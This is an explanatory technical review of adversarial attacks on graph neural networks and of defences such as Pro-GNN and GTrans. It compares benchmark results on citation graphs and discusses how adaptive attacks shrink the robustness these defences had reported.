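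When the attacker changed 25% of the edges, the other four defences in the comparison all scored below the network without edges on the citation graphs Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. These were GCN-SVD, GCN-Jaccard, the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and RGCN, which represents nodes as probability distributions and gives less weight to uncertain values. A user who knew of such an attack would have done better to discard the graph than to use any of these defences.

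In practice the user doesn't know the perturbation rate, so Pro-GNN's advantage is that it works reasonably well at every rate tested. Discarding Cora's edges as a precaution would lower accuracy by 21 points on a clean graph, whereas Pro-GNN lowers it by half a point.

### Which assumptions do the work?

Jin and colleagues also tested the nuclear norm, the most useful single penalty, on Cora at a 10% perturbation rate. Adding it with a suitable weight raised accuracy by more than 10% over a version without it. The full method beat the GCN by 8.6 points at that rate, so nearly all of that lead seems to depend on the nuclear norm.

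The features matter more under heavier attacks. The table compares the full Pro-GNN on Cora with a version that lacks only the smoothness term.

| Perturbation rate | Without feature smoothness | Complete Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.4% | 83.0% |
| 5% | 82.8% | 82.3% |
| 10% | 77.9% | 79.0% |
| 15% | 76.0% | 76.4% |
| 20% | 68.8% | 73.3% |
| 25% | 56.5% | 69.7% |

Up to the 15% rate, the smoothness term made hardly any difference. At 25% it added 13 points, and without it the method scored lower than a network with no edges. The structural terms presumably fail here because there are enough false edges to shape the strongest components of the matrix. The attack doesn't change the papers' words, which still provide evidence about each edge.

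This dependence on features varies by graph. At the 25% rate, the smoothness term added 2.5 points on Citeseer and almost nothing on Pubmed, where the other terms alone reached 86.7% accuracy.

Joint learning doesn't explain Pro-GNN's success on heavily poisoned graphs, because it clearly beat the two-stage repair only under light attacks.

### Attacks on single nodes and random edges

Jin and colleagues also ran Nettack, which concentrates its changes on one target. They targeted only test nodes with more than ten neighbours and allowed one to five changes per target. *RGDM*, the 2026 paper on graph diffusion, lists accuracies for this type of test. Its Metattack figures for the GCN and Pro-GNN match the 2020 figures to the first decimal, so its Nettack figures probably come from the same source.

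| Graph | GCN, no attack | GCN, five changes | Pro-GNN, no attack | Pro-GNN, five changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.4% | 55.5% | 84.8% | 66.9% |
| Citeseer | 81.0% | 47.6% | 82.1% | 71.3% |
| Polblogs | 97.0% | 93.0% | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| Pubmed | 88.1% | 68.3% | 88.5% | 72.2% |

On Citeseer, Pro-GNN saved almost 24 points of accuracy. On Pubmed it saved only four, although it had lost almost no accuracy there under Metattack. One possible reason is that the false edges here are concentrated on individual nodes. Five false edges added to a node with 11 genuine neighbours make up nearly a third of its neighbourhood. Metattack makes far more changes but spreads them over the whole graph, so most nodes keep a majority of genuine neighbours.

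The choice of targets limits what this test can show. The test left out nodes with as few as four neighbours, the average in Cora, although these are the easiest to attack.

The third attack inserted random edges, in amounts from 0% to 100%, and Pro-GNN outperformed every other method at all levels. This fits the theory behind its low-rank and sparsity penalties, which assumes independent errors. Random edges are also the easiest case for any defence, because no attacker has chosen them to cause harm or look genuine.

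### Measuring robustness against an informed attacker

All these attacks were designed against a different model from the one they were tested on. Mujkanovic and colleagues argued that such tests show only how well a defence suppresses one narrow kind of change. In research on image classifiers, defences that had passed similar tests failed against attacks designed specifically for them. Almost none of the graph-defence papers that Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed included such adaptive attacks.

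From the 49 defences in their survey they selected seven, usually the most cited one in each category. They made the selection before running any experiments and reported the results for all seven. Pro-GNN, GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD represented the defences that repair the graph. The other four were:

- RGCN, from the 2020 comparison.
- GNNGuard, which reduces the weight of neighbours with dissimilar features in every layer of the network.
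- GRAND, which removes features at random during training and rewards consistent predictions.
- Soft-Median-GDC, the smooth-median defence of Geisler and colleagues.

The experiments used Citeseer and Cora ML. Cora ML has the same numbers of nodes, edges, classes and features as the Cora graph in the Pro-GNN tests, so the two studies apparently used the same graph under different names. The experiments also divided the nodes in the same proportions, 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing, with five random splits.

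For every defence, they ran several attacks with full knowledge of the model and the data and kept the most damaging result at each budget. They tested both evasion and poisoning, on whole graphs and on single target nodes with between one and 25 neighbours. They also tuned both the defences and the undefended GCN for robustness, which almost always helped and made the comparison fairer to the GCN than the earlier one.

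A defence can be strong at one budget and weak at another, so they needed a measure that covered the whole range. For attacks on whole graphs, they used the relative area under the curve:

RAUC = ∫ (c(b) − a) db, from b = 0 to b = b₀

- c(b) is the accuracy that remains after the strongest attack with budget b.
- a is the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges.
- b₀ is the budget at which the accuracy curve falls to a.

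They then rescaled the area so that 0% means the accuracy of the network without edges and 100% means perfect accuracy at every budget. The measure stops at b₀ because, beyond that budget, a user would do better to discard the graph. A defence that gains robustness by losing a lot of accuracy on clean data also scores lower, since its curve starts low.

The Metattack results on Cora illustrate the calculation before rescaling. The GCN's accuracy starts 21.4 points above the no-edge level of 62.1% and falls to that level at a budget of about 18% of edges. The area between its curve and the no-edge level is about 178, in accuracy points times percent of edges. Pro-GNN's accuracy is still 7.6 points above the no-edge level at a budget of 25%, and the area under its curve and above that level is 384 up to that budget. By this measure, Pro-GNN looks more than twice as robust as the GCN under an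 attack that isn't designed against it.

For attacks on single nodes, they used the ordinary area under the curve. They needed no cut-off because the attacks misled almost every target within the maximum budget, which was twice the target's number of neighbours.

### What the adaptive attacks found

Adaptive attacks reduced measured robustness by 40% on average, compared with attacks transferred from an ordinary GCN. The 40% is a relative reduction in the area, not a loss of 40 points in accuracy. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The average includes the near-total collapse of GCN-SVD, so the typical loss was probably smaller. But the transferred attacks on whole graphs were already stronger than those in most earlier papers, because Mujkanovic and colleagues chose the best of several.

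Almost half of the defences did worse than the tuned GCN under the strongest attacks on whole graphs, and most of the others were about as robust as the GCN. The exceptions were GRAND and the defence based on a soft median, which kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their designers had reported. Pro-GNN's large lead over the GCN in the 2020 tests had shrunk to a marginal gain or disappeared.

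Results also varied between the two graphs. GRAND, for example, did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora ML. Researchers develop most defences on these same graphs, so a defence may be even weaker on others.

Two mechanisms make repairs so exposed to informed attackers. If a defence looks for links between dissimilar nodes because known adversarial edges connect such nodes, the attacker can choose other edges. The attacker can also add penalties like those of Pro-GNN to the attack's objective and search for harmful changes that keep them low.

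A result from Mujkanovic and colleagues casts particular doubt on Pro-GNN's low-rank term, the nuclear norm, which contributed most in the 2020 tests. To save time, they left this term out of the models they used to plan their attacks, and the attacks worked just as well against the complete method.

The comparison with the GCN may even overstate the defences' advantage. Every attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, because a stronger attack may exist. Researchers have spent years improving attacks on the GCN, so its bound is probably close to its true robustness. Attacks on the individual defences are newer and have more room for improvement.

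### Why the two simple filters failed

GCN-Jaccard was the easiest defence to defeat. Mujkanovic and colleagues had a first successful attack after about half an hour of work. The attacker only has to choose pairs of papers that share enough words to pass the filter, and there are plenty of such pairs even between classes. The successful attacks on GCN-Jaccard linked nodes of different classes just as often as attacks on the undefended GCN did, so the filter hardly restricted the attacker.

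They found the same weakness on ogbn-arxiv, a graph of 169,343 papers. Its features are continuous numbers instead of word counts, so they replaced Jaccard similarity with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two feature vectors. The filter gave some protection against an attack that didn't account for it, but did slightly worse than no defence against an adaptive attack. This experiment used a single random seed.

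GCN-SVD took about three days to defeat but failed much more severely. On Cora ML, an attacker who changed 2% of the edges (about 100) reduced its accuracy to below 24%. The undefended GCN scored 76.6% in the earlier Metattack tests with more than twice as many changes, so here the defence made the network far more fragile.

The successful attacks on GCN-SVD mostly added edges between nodes with many neighbours. GCN-SVD keeps only the strongest singular components, which mostly describe a few such nodes, so false edges between them survive. The truncation also removes most genuine edges elsewhere in the graph, which gives the surviving false edges an unusually large influence.

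This explanation matters for Pro-GNN too, since both defences assume that attacks mainly enlarge the small singular values. Mujkanovic and colleagues compared the singular values before and after their attacks. Attacks aimed at GCN-SVD changed the large values more, and the small values less, than attacks on an ordinary GCN. Some effective attacks on the ordinary GCN also changed the large values, so even an attack on an undefended model need not produce the pattern these defences rely on. The pattern in earlier experiments was specific to the attacks that researchers had examined.

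LowBlow, the attack by Entezari and colleagues on the strong components, was easier to notice than Nettack. The adaptive attacks were limited only in how many edges they changed, so they too may have visibly altered the degree distribution. Mujkanovic and colleagues replied that a defender who has never seen the clean graph cannot easily tell what distribution is normal. They also cited earlier evidence that restricting changes to the degree distribution barely weakens an attack, but that evidence comes from Metattack and does not show that an attack on GCN-SVD could remain as effective under the same restriction.

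### Pro-GNN's remaining lead, in numbers

*ProTransformer* (2024), a paper on making attention-based networks more robust, compares Pro-GNN with the GCN under an adaptive PGD attack on Cora-ML. The results are averages over five random splits. The last column gives Pro-GNN's lead on Cora in the 2020 Metattack experiments.

| Edges changed | GCN | Pro-GNN | Lead under adaptive PGD | Lead under Metattack |
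|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.0% | 85.6% | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| 10% | 69.6% | 71.0% | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| 20% | 60.9% | 63.0% | 2.1 | 13.8 |
| 30% | 54.2% | 56.8% | 2.6 | – |
| 40% | 48.4% | 51.3% | 2.9 | – |

The two attacks did about the same harm to the undefended GCN. At 10% it scored 69.6% under PGD and 70.4% under Metattack, and at 20% it scored 60.9% and 59.6%. A difference in overall attack strength therefore can't explain the change in the last two columns. Pro-GNN suppressed most of the Metattack changes, which were optimised against another model, but very few of the PGD changes, which were optimised against Pro-GNN itself.

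Pro-GNN's remaining lead looks even smaller when both models are compared with a network that uses no edges. If that network scores about 62% on this graph, as it did on Cora, an attacker has to change roughly 19% of the edges before the GCN does no better than it, and 21% before Pro-GNN does no better.

Even this lead may be an overestimate. Mujkanovic and colleagues warned that applying PGD directly to a defence produces an adaptive attack, but possibly a weak one. Pro-GNN resisted their first attempts, and they had to make several adjustments to the attack. The best result in *ProTransformer* came from a more robust variant of the graph attention network, which still scored 66.5% with 40% of the edges changed. That score may also be too high, because a standard attack may have failed to exploit the model's weaknesses.

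### How much does a real attacker know?

A defender of Pro-GNN could argue that few attackers could mount such an attack, since they would need the complete graph, all the features, the known classes, and the details of the defence and its training. Ngo and colleagues call full access to a model a strong but often unrealistic assumption, and they excluded attacks designed to circumvent a particular defence from their benchmark for that reason. Mujkanovic and colleagues partly agree, writing that transferred attacks also matter for security because a real adversary is unlikely to know everything.

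Even simple defences can work well against less informed attackers. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, GNNGuard cut the share of Cora targets that Nettack could mislead with a single edge from nearly a third to about 7%, in both evasion and poisoning attacks. But GNNGuard, much like GCN-Jaccard, relies on the similarity of neighbours' features, so an informed attacker can make it nearly useless by linking nodes with very similar features.

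Low error rates under attack can also be misleading because a defence can achieve them by making the GNN ignore the graph. On Chameleon, a graph where linked nodes often belong to different classes, GNNGuard deleted every edge. No attack on the edges could then change any prediction, and Ngo and colleagues recorded a misclassification rate of zero.

Attackers can also do considerable harm with partial knowledge. When Mujkanovic and colleagues tested the attacked graphs from each experiment on all the other models, the attack designed for a model was the most effective against it in 15 of 16 cases. But some transferred attacks were nearly as strong, especially those aimed at Pro-GNN. An attacker who doesn't know which defence is in use can therefore design an attack against Pro-GNN, whose code is public, and hope it works on the actual target.

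The randomness of training gave Pro-GNN little protection once an attack took several independently trained copies into account. Changes planned on a single copy harmed a second copy only if both had started from the same random numbers, which an outsider would not know.

Testing against an attacker with full knowledge is useful even if such attackers are rare, because a defence that withstands the strongest attack will probably withstand weaker ones too. Success against Metattack gives no such assurance. The right standard for a user depends on the setting. A fraudster who can add a few links and see only part of a payment network is much closer to the attacker in the 2020 tests. A well-resourced group attacking a citation graph could come close to the attacker in the adaptive tests, because the graph, the texts and most of the methods are public.

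### Newer comparisons

Six years after its publication, Pro-GNN still appears in comparisons of defences, and it still does well when the attack ignores the defence. *RGDM* sets it beside four other defences under Metattack at the 25% rate:

| Graph | GCORNs | HANG | STABLE | Pro-GNN | SG-GSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 69.5% | 68.7% | 69.6% | 69.7% | 77.8% |
| Citeseer | 65.2% | 66.4% | 65.6% | 69.0% | 72.7% |
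| Polblogs | 66.6% | 65.8% | 80.0% | 63.2% | 87.8% |
| Pubmed | 70.8% | 85.1% | 86.0% | 86.8% | 87.2% |

Only SG-GSR clearly outperforms Pro-GNN on Cora and Citeseer, and the two are nearly equal on Pubmed. Pro-GNN comes last on Polblogs, where it has no features to use. Its row appears to repeat the 2020 results, so the table doesn't independently confirm them. The differences of a tenth of a point on Cora don't establish a ranking.

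*RGDM* also used Pro-GNN as a component. Its generator adds new labelled nodes to the attacked graph and links them to existing ones, without removing any edges. Training Pro-GNN on the enlarged graph raised its accuracy on Cora from 69.7% to 72.3% at the 25% rate. A plain GCN gained much more, from 47.5% to 61.4%, but remained below the 62.1% achieved by a network that uses no edges.

Some later papers include adaptive tests. *RGDM* uses a version of Metattack with full knowledge of the generator and of SG-GSR. Under this attack, SG-GSR scored 74.8% on Cora, three points less than under ordinary Metattack, and the two methods combined scored 77.8%. These losses are small compared with those in the evaluation by Mujkanovic and colleagues. However, Metattack never revises a change it has made, and they generally found slightly stronger poisoning attacks with a version of PGD that can. *RGDM*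 itself cautions that its tests do not establish immunity to every adaptive attack.

Old adaptive attacks are also being reused to test new methods. Mujkanovic and colleagues published the attacked graphs from their experiments as a minimum test for new defences. In *GPROMPTSHIELD*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a method for adapting pre-trained GNNs to new tasks on graphs from this collection, which they put at 2,700, choosing those aimed at GCN-SVD, GCN-Jaccard, GNNGuard and GRAND. This is a harder test than Metattack alone and takes little effort, but it can miss serious weaknesses because none of the attacks was designed for the method under test. For example, GCN-SVD would have passed part of the minimum test without the graphs aimed specifically at it, even though changing 2% of the edges is enough to destroy its accuracy.

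## How does test-time graph transformation repair a graph without retraining the model?

Pro-GNN has to train a new network for every graph it repairs. This takes a lot of computation if the network is large, and is impossible for a user who has a trained model but can't retrain it. GTrans leaves the trained model unchanged and edits the graph before the model classifies it. *Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced GTrans and tested it on ogbn-arxiv. After an evasion attack that changed 25% of the edges, GTrans raised a GCN's accuracy from 19.6% to 63.0%. However, the attack was not designed against GTrans, and much of the gain depended on known class labels.

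### The problem GTrans sets

GTrans looks for an edited graph on which a fixed model makes fewer errors:

minimise L( f(A′, X′), Y ) over the permitted A′ and X′

Here f is the trained GNN, A′ and X′ are the edited adjacency and feature matrices, Y holds the true classes of the test nodes, and L is the classification loss. The defender doesn't know Y, because the model has to predict those classes. GTrans therefore needs a substitute for L, as well as a way to search through possible edits.

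The method suits evasion attacks, where the model was trained on clean data. A poisoning attack damages the model's weights, so even a perfect repair of the edges would leave most of the harm.

Editing the data can also fix errors that changing the weights cannot. Jin, Zhao and colleagues give the example of two nodes from different classes whose neighbourhood averages are 0.45 and 0.53. One false edge lowers the second average to 0.45. A classifier that uses only these averages must then put both nodes in the same class, whatever its weights are. Deleting the false edge restores the second average to 0.53, so the classifier can separate the nodes again.

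### Editing features and edges

GTrans writes the edited graph as

X′ = X + Δ_X and A′ = A ⊕ Δ_A

The matrix Δ_X can hold any real numbers, so each feature can increase or decrease by any amount. Δ_A holds a 1 wherever GTrans flips an entry of the adjacency matrix, and the symbol ⊕ (exclusive or) means that a flip turns a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1. A budget B limits the total number of flips. The features have no such limit, and they stay close to their original values only because GTrans takes a few small steps.

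Gradient descent can't search over zeros and ones, so GTrans lets each flip take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. An existing edge with a flip value of 0.3 has a strength of 0.7. Xu and colleagues used the same relaxation in their PGD attack, and GTrans uses the same kind of update to repair the graph:

Δ_A ← Π( Δ_A − η∇L )

Here η is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the flips, and Π projects the result onto the nearest permitted point. The projection first clips every value to the range from 0 to 1. If the total then exceeds the budget B, it subtracts the same number γ from every value and clips again, choosing γ so that the total is exactly B.

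Suppose the budget B is 2 and a gradient step has produced the flip values 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. They sum to 2.7, which is 0.7 over the budget. The projection subtracts 0.7/4 = 0.175 from each, leaving 0.725, 0.625, 0.425 and 0.225.

Simple division works here only because none of the values reaches zero. With a fifth value of 0.1, the total would be 2.8 and an equal share of the excess would be 0.16. But the fifth value can fall by only 0.1, so the new total would be 2.06, still over the budget. GTrans therefore finds γ by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains the answer. Starting with the interval from 0 to 0.9, it tries 0.45 (total 0.95, too low), then 0.225 (total 1.8, too low), then 0.1125 (total 2.25, too high) and so on, until it settles at 0.175, which reduces the fifth value to zero.

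GTrans alternates between editing the features and editing the edges. In the attack experiment, it repeated a cycle of one feature step followed by four edge steps, for 50 steps in total. Finally, to turn the relaxed adjacency matrix back into whole edges, it treats each entry as the probability of an edge, draws several complete graphs at random and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

If all four values in the example belong to existing edges, a draw deletes two edges on average. About 4% of draws delete all four, so the budget applies to the average and not to each draw. On a graph with a million edges, the relative difference between a draw and the average is negligible.

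### Why it searches only existing edges

The nodes of ogbn-arxiv form about 14 billion pairs, but the graph has only 1.2 million edges. GTrans considers flipping only the existing edges. Jin, Zhao and colleagues considered searching random blocks of pairs, as PRBCD does, but judged this too slow because it takes hundreds of steps to perform well.

This restriction makes every flip a deletion, so GTrans can remove an edge that the attacker added but can't restore one that the attacker deleted. Pro-GNN can in principle restore deleted edges.

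This restriction weakens the defence very little against the usual attacks. When PRBCD changed 20% of the edges in ogbn-arxiv, about 99.9% of its changes were additions. An attacker who knew about the restriction could delete edges instead, and GTrans could not restore them. But deletions generally do less harm than additions, so the attacker would probably need to change more edges to do the same damage.

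### A substitute for the missing labels

In place of the true loss, GTrans minimises a surrogate loss that requires no labels. It comes from contrastive learning, a way of training models by making two versions of the same item similar and different items dissimilar. GTrans uses it to adjust the graph instead of the model. It compares three representations of each node i, all taken from the layer before the model's last:

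- zᵢ comes from the current graph.
- ẑᵢ comes from a copy of the graph with half of its edges removed at random.
- z̃ᵢ comes from a copy in which GTrans has shuffled the features among the nodes, so most nodes have the wrong ones.

The loss is

L_s = Σᵢ (1 − cos(ẑᵢ, zᵢ)) − Σᵢ (1 − cos(z̃ᵢ, zᵢ))

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. The first sum is small when a node's representation changes little after losing half of its edges. The second sum pushes the node away from its shuffled version. Without it, the loss could reach its minimum by giving every node the same representation.

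The physics paper from the earlier example (value 0.1, genuine neighbours 0.3 and 0.2, false neighbour −0.8) shows why the first sum can help to find false edges. The cosine similarity of two single numbers is 1 if their signs agree and −1 if they differ. The paper's average is negative with all three neighbours and in every random copy that keeps the false edge, but positive in every copy that drops it. If each edge has an even chance of being dropped, the paper's term in the first sum is 0 half the time and 2 otherwise, so its mean is 1. Once GTrans deletes the false edge, every copy gives a positive average and the term falls to 0.

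Deleting all three edges would also reduce the term to 0, since a node without edges has none to lose. The first sum therefore favours deleting edges in general, so the budget is needed to limit the deletions.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues also proved that minimising the first sum approximately pulls nodes of the same class together. The proof assumes that classes are equal in size and that removing random edges yields a valid example of the same class. A successful attack makes the second assumption less plausible, because the result for a node can then depend on which edges remain.

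### When does a lower surrogate loss mean fewer errors?

The main theorem in the GTrans paper gives a condition under which a step that lowers the surrogate loss also lowers the true one. Let g_c be the gradient of the true classification loss L_c with respect to the graph G, and let g_s be the gradient of the surrogate. Their correlation is

ρ = (g_c · g_s) / (‖g_c‖ ‖g_s‖)

It is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Let M be an upper limit on the curvature of the true loss, meaning how quickly its gradient can change. If ρ > 0 and the step size ε is smaller than 2ρ‖g_c‖ / (M‖g_s‖), then

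L_c(G − εg_s) < L_c(G)

The proof expands the true loss around the current graph, which gives

L_c(G − εg_s) ≤ L_c(G) − ερ‖g_c‖‖g_s‖ + ½ε²M‖g_s‖²

The middle term is the benefit of moving in a useful direction, and the last term is the most that curvature can reduce that benefit. The benefit grows with ε and the possible reduction with ε², so a small enough step always lowers the true loss. Suppose ‖g_c‖ = 1, ‖g_s‖ = 2, M = 5 and ρ = 0.3. The step size must then be below 0.06 to guarantee an improvement, and a step of 0.03 lowers the true loss by at least 0.018 − 0.009 = 0.009. If ρ is only 0.1, the limit falls to 0.02, and the same step of 0.03 could raise the loss by up to 0.003.

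A defender can't check this condition because computing ρ requires the test labels. Jin, Zhao and colleagues used the labels to plot ρ on one test graph derived from Cora, and the true loss generally fell while ρ was positive. When they replaced the contrastive loss with one that rewards confident predictions, ρ eventually turned negative and the true loss began to rise, so too many steps can undo an earlier gain. The project's code page, *Implementation of "Empowering Graph Neural Networks with Test-Time Graph Transformation"*, warns that the method needs careful tuning and recommends small learning rates and few steps.

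The correlation can also be negative from the start. Suppose the attacker had linked the physics paper to two biology papers, each with a value of −0.8. The average is then negative unless a random copy drops both false edges, which happens a quarter of the time, so the paper's term in the first sum has a mean of 0.5. Deleting one false edge raises this mean to 1, and deleting both lowers it to 0. Edits made one at a time would therefore tend to keep both edges. Real representations have many dimensions and change more smoothly, but a node with enough false neighbours can still be stable in the wrong class.

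The theorem also doesn't cover the whole GTrans algorithm. It assumes a smooth loss, but the loss of a GCN with ReLU isn't smooth everywhere. It also describes a single plain gradient step, whereas GTrans takes many steps, projects the flips back into the budget and then rounds them to whole edges. The theorem explains why the surrogate might work, but it doesn't guarantee that the repaired graph is better than the attacked one.

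No surrogate loss worked best on every graph. In tests on data that differed from the training data, the contrastive loss was better than the alternatives on most graphs. On ogbn-arxiv, a loss that rewards similar representations for linked nodes raised accuracy from 38.6% to 44.9%, while the contrastive loss reached 41.6%. On Elliptic, a graph of Bitcoin transactions, the linked-node loss gave worse results than no repair.

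### The attack on ogbn-arxiv

Jin, Zhao and colleagues attacked ogbn-arxiv with PRBCD after training the models. They compared GTrans with the undefended GCN and several defences, including GAT, RGCN and GCN-Jaccard. Pro-GNN and GCN-SVD are missing because they ran out of memory.

| Edges changed | GCN | RGCN | GAT | GCN-Jaccard | GTrans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57.5% | 61.6% | 64.6% | 65.0% | 66.3% |
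| 10% | 48.0% | 58.2% | 61.2% | 63.3% | 65.2% |
| 15% | 38.0% | 55.9% | 59.0% | 61.8% | 64.4% |
| 20% | 29.1% | 54.4% | 57.3% | 60.6% | 63.4% |
| 25% | 19.6% | 52.8% | 55.9% | 59.2% | 63.0% |

GTrans was the most accurate method at every attack rate. Between the 5% and 25% rates, its accuracy fell 3.3 points, while the GCN's fell 38. GTrans's lead over GCN-Jaccard, a far simpler method, grew from 1.3 to 3.8 points. The comparison includes neither the clean graph nor a network that ignores edges, so it doesn't show how much accuracy GTrans loses when there is no attack, or how much of its accuracy depends on the edges it keeps.

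The attacked graph contains the nodes on which the model was trained, and their classes are known, so Jin, Zhao and colleagues added the ordinary classification loss on these nodes to GTrans's contrastive surrogate loss. The training nodes make up 54% of ogbn-arxiv, or about 91,000 papers. The next table shows the separate contributions of the two losses and the two kinds of edit.

| Version of GTrans | Accuracy, 5% changed | Accuracy, 25% changed |
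|---|---|---|
| No repair | 57.5% | 19.6% |
| Contrastive loss only | 62.4% | 52.6% |
| Training labels only | 65.5% | 61.6% |
| Both losses | 66.3% | 63.0% |
| Both losses, editing only features | 64.2% | 58.8% |
| Both losses, editing only edges | 65.9% | 60.2% |

The training labels were more useful than the contrastive loss. At the 25% rate, adding the contrastive loss to the labels gained only 1.4 points. Without labels, GTrans scored 52.6%, 33 points better than no repair but below GAT and GCN-Jaccard. GCN-Jaccard also benefited from labels, which Jin, Zhao and colleagues used to choose its threshold. GTrans would probably do worse on a graph with few labelled nodes, or on a new graph with none.

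Editing only the features leaves every false edge in place, yet it recovers 39 of the 43 points that the complete method recovers. The attack seems to depend on a precise match between the false edges, the features and the GCN's weights, and fairly small changes to the features are enough to disrupt it. GAT's 55.9% supports this reading, as GAT has different weights and does not edit the graph. Much of the gain may therefore come from disrupting an attack tuned to one model, and the rest from removing false edges.

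### Which edges did GTrans delete?

Jin, Zhao and colleagues report that at the 20% rate GTrans removed 77% of the adversarial edges and 30% of all edges in the attacked graph, including the adversarial ones. Their edge counts appear to include each link twice, once in each direction.

| | Clean | Attacked | After GCN-Jaccard | After GTrans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All edges | 2,316,000 | 2,778,000 | 1,754,000 | 1,945,000 |
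| Adversarial edges | 0 | 463,000 | 118,000 | 108,000 |
| Genuine edges missing | 0 | 600 | 679,000 | 479,000 |
| Homophily ratio | 0.654 | 0.548 | 0.636 | 0.689 |

GTrans used its full budget of 30% of the edges, deleting 833,000. More than half of these deletions were mistakes, since about 478,000 of the edges were genuine and 355,000 were adversarial. GTrans still did much better than random deletion, removing 77% of the adversarial edges and 21% of the genuine ones, while random deletion would have removed 30% of each. GCN-Jaccard removed almost as many adversarial edges but deleted 200,000 more genuine ones than GTrans did.

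The homophily ratios help explain why GTrans's many mistakes did little harm. They imply that it deleted about 650,000 edges between classes and only 180,000 within classes, so roughly 300,000 of the genuine edges it removed linked papers on different subjects. Such links are of little use to a GCN. The repaired graph is more homophilous than the clean one.

Jiang, Qiu and Huang (2025), in *Does Homophily Help in Robust Test-time Node Classification?*, analysed this trade-off for a fixed classifier on a random graph with two classes. For a node with s neighbours from its own class and d from the other, their formula for the probability of an error becomes

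Φ( −(a/2) · (s − d) / √(s + d) )

where a is the distance between the average features of the two classes, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. A higher value of (s − d)/√(s + d) means fewer errors. The square root appears because an average over more neighbours contains less noise.

A node with seven neighbours from its own class and three from the other has a value of 4/√10, or 1.26. Deleting one neighbour of each kind leaves the difference at four and raises the value to 4/√8, or 1.41, and deleting a second pair would raise it again. If the repair instead deletes two neighbours from the node's own class and one from the other, the value falls to 3/√7, or 1.13. A repair can therefore raise the value despite many mistakes, as long as it deletes enough edges between classes. GTrans deleted 3.6 edges between classes for every edge within a class. The formula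 is only a rough guide to ogbn-arxiv, which has 40 classes and where an attacker chose the false edges deliberately.

The budget also has to suit the attack. At the 20% rate, GTrans scored 56.7% with a budget of 0.5% of the edges, 59.9% with 10% and 63.5% with 30%. A defender who doesn't know the perturbation rate has to guess the right budget. Jin, Zhao and colleagues used 30% throughout, even when the attacker had changed only 5% of the edges. If GTrans used its full budget in that case, at least five of every six edges it deleted were genuine.

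### Did the attacker know about GTrans?

The GTrans paper describes no attack that takes the repair into account. The attacked graphs are provided as files on GTrans's code page, so the false edges are chosen before GTrans starts. The results should therefore be compared with Pro-GNN's results against Metattack, not with the adaptive tests that erased most of Pro-GNN's lead.

GCN-Jaccard scored 59.2% in the GTrans comparison, almost 40 points more than the undefended GCN. On the same graph, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that a similar filter did slightly worse than no defence once the attacker took it into account. A defence can therefore score well in the kind of test that GTrans passed and still have no robustness to an informed attacker.

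GTrans might be harder to defeat than a fixed filter because it reacts to the edges the attacker adds. But an attacker with a copy of the model could also run the repair and keep only the false edges that still cause errors afterwards. This would be slow, since every trial would need a new repair, though the attacker could save time by simulating only a few of the 50 steps. The attacker could also look for edges that make the correlation ρ negative, so that GTrans's updates increase the error. GTrans's randomness may not protect it, since randomness in training did little for Pro-GNN.

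### Corrupted features and shifted data

Jin, Zhao and colleagues designed GTrans for more than attacks, and in another experiment they replaced the features of some test nodes with random numbers. With 30% of Cora's nodes corrupted, GTrans raised the GCN's accuracy from 36.4% to 67.3%. Almost all of the gain came from editing features, since editing only edges raised it to just 37.0%. The repaired graph also helped other models. GAT scored 21.2% on the corrupted graph and 58.6% on a version that GTrans had repaired using the GCN.

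A model can also fail because the data has changed since it was trained, which is called distribution shift. For ogbn-arxiv, Jin, Zhao and colleagues trained a GCN on papers published before 2011 and tested it on papers from 2014 to 2020. GTrans raised its accuracy from 38.6% to 41.6%. On Elliptic, GTrans raised the F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) from 50.9% to 55.9%. In these experiments, they had no labels for the test graphs and used only the contrastive loss.

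Jiang and colleagues challenged the result on ogbn-arxiv. Citations have a direction, and the GCN in that experiment passed information only one way along them. GTrans adds the reverse links before it starts editing. Jiang and colleagues separated the two effects:

| Method on the directed graph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GCN | 39.2% |
| GCN after adding the reverse links | 45.2% |
| GTrans, with reverse links | 40.7% |
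| GTrans, without reverse links | 32.8% |

Adding only the reverse links worked better than GTrans, and without them GTrans lowered accuracy by six points. When every method started from an undirected graph, the GCN scored 50.1% and GTrans 49.9%. GTrans kept a clear advantage on some other datasets, including Elliptic, where it scored 56.5% and the GCN 52.4%. The criticism probably doesn't apply to the attack experiment, because its clean graph had 2.3 million edges, twice the number of citations, and so seems to have already contained the reverse links.

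### Later methods

Most of the work after GTrans deals with distribution shift. It falls roughly into attempts to edit the edges better, to avoid editing them, and to adapt the model as well.

GrapHoST, Jiang and colleagues' method, replaces the contrastive loss with a model trained to score edges. Before testing, the model learns from the training graph which edges join nodes of the same class and which join nodes of different classes, giving extra weight to the rarer kind. At test time it scores every edge, uses the score as the edge's weight and deletes the edges it predicts are most harmful. On graphs where linked nodes usually differ, it instead removes links between similar nodes. GrapHoST scored 54.8% on the undirected ogbn-arxiv, about five points more than GTrans, and 64.3% on Elliptic. The method depends on the training graph being clean and on the test graph following similar patterns.

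In *Structural Alignment Improves Graph Test-Time Adaptation*, Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that GTrans addresses poor representations, which are a symptom of the shift, and relies on an arbitrary choice of how to alter the graph for comparison. Their method, TSA, corrects the mix of neighbours directly. Suppose a typical physics paper's neighbours are 80% physics papers and 20% biology papers in the training graph, but 60% and 40% in the test graph. TSA multiplies messages from physics neighbours by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, and messages from biology neighbours by 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The true classes are unknown, so TSA uses the model's predictions and applies these weights only where the predictions for both connected nodes are confident. This could be risky under attack, because an attacker can make the model confidently wrong.

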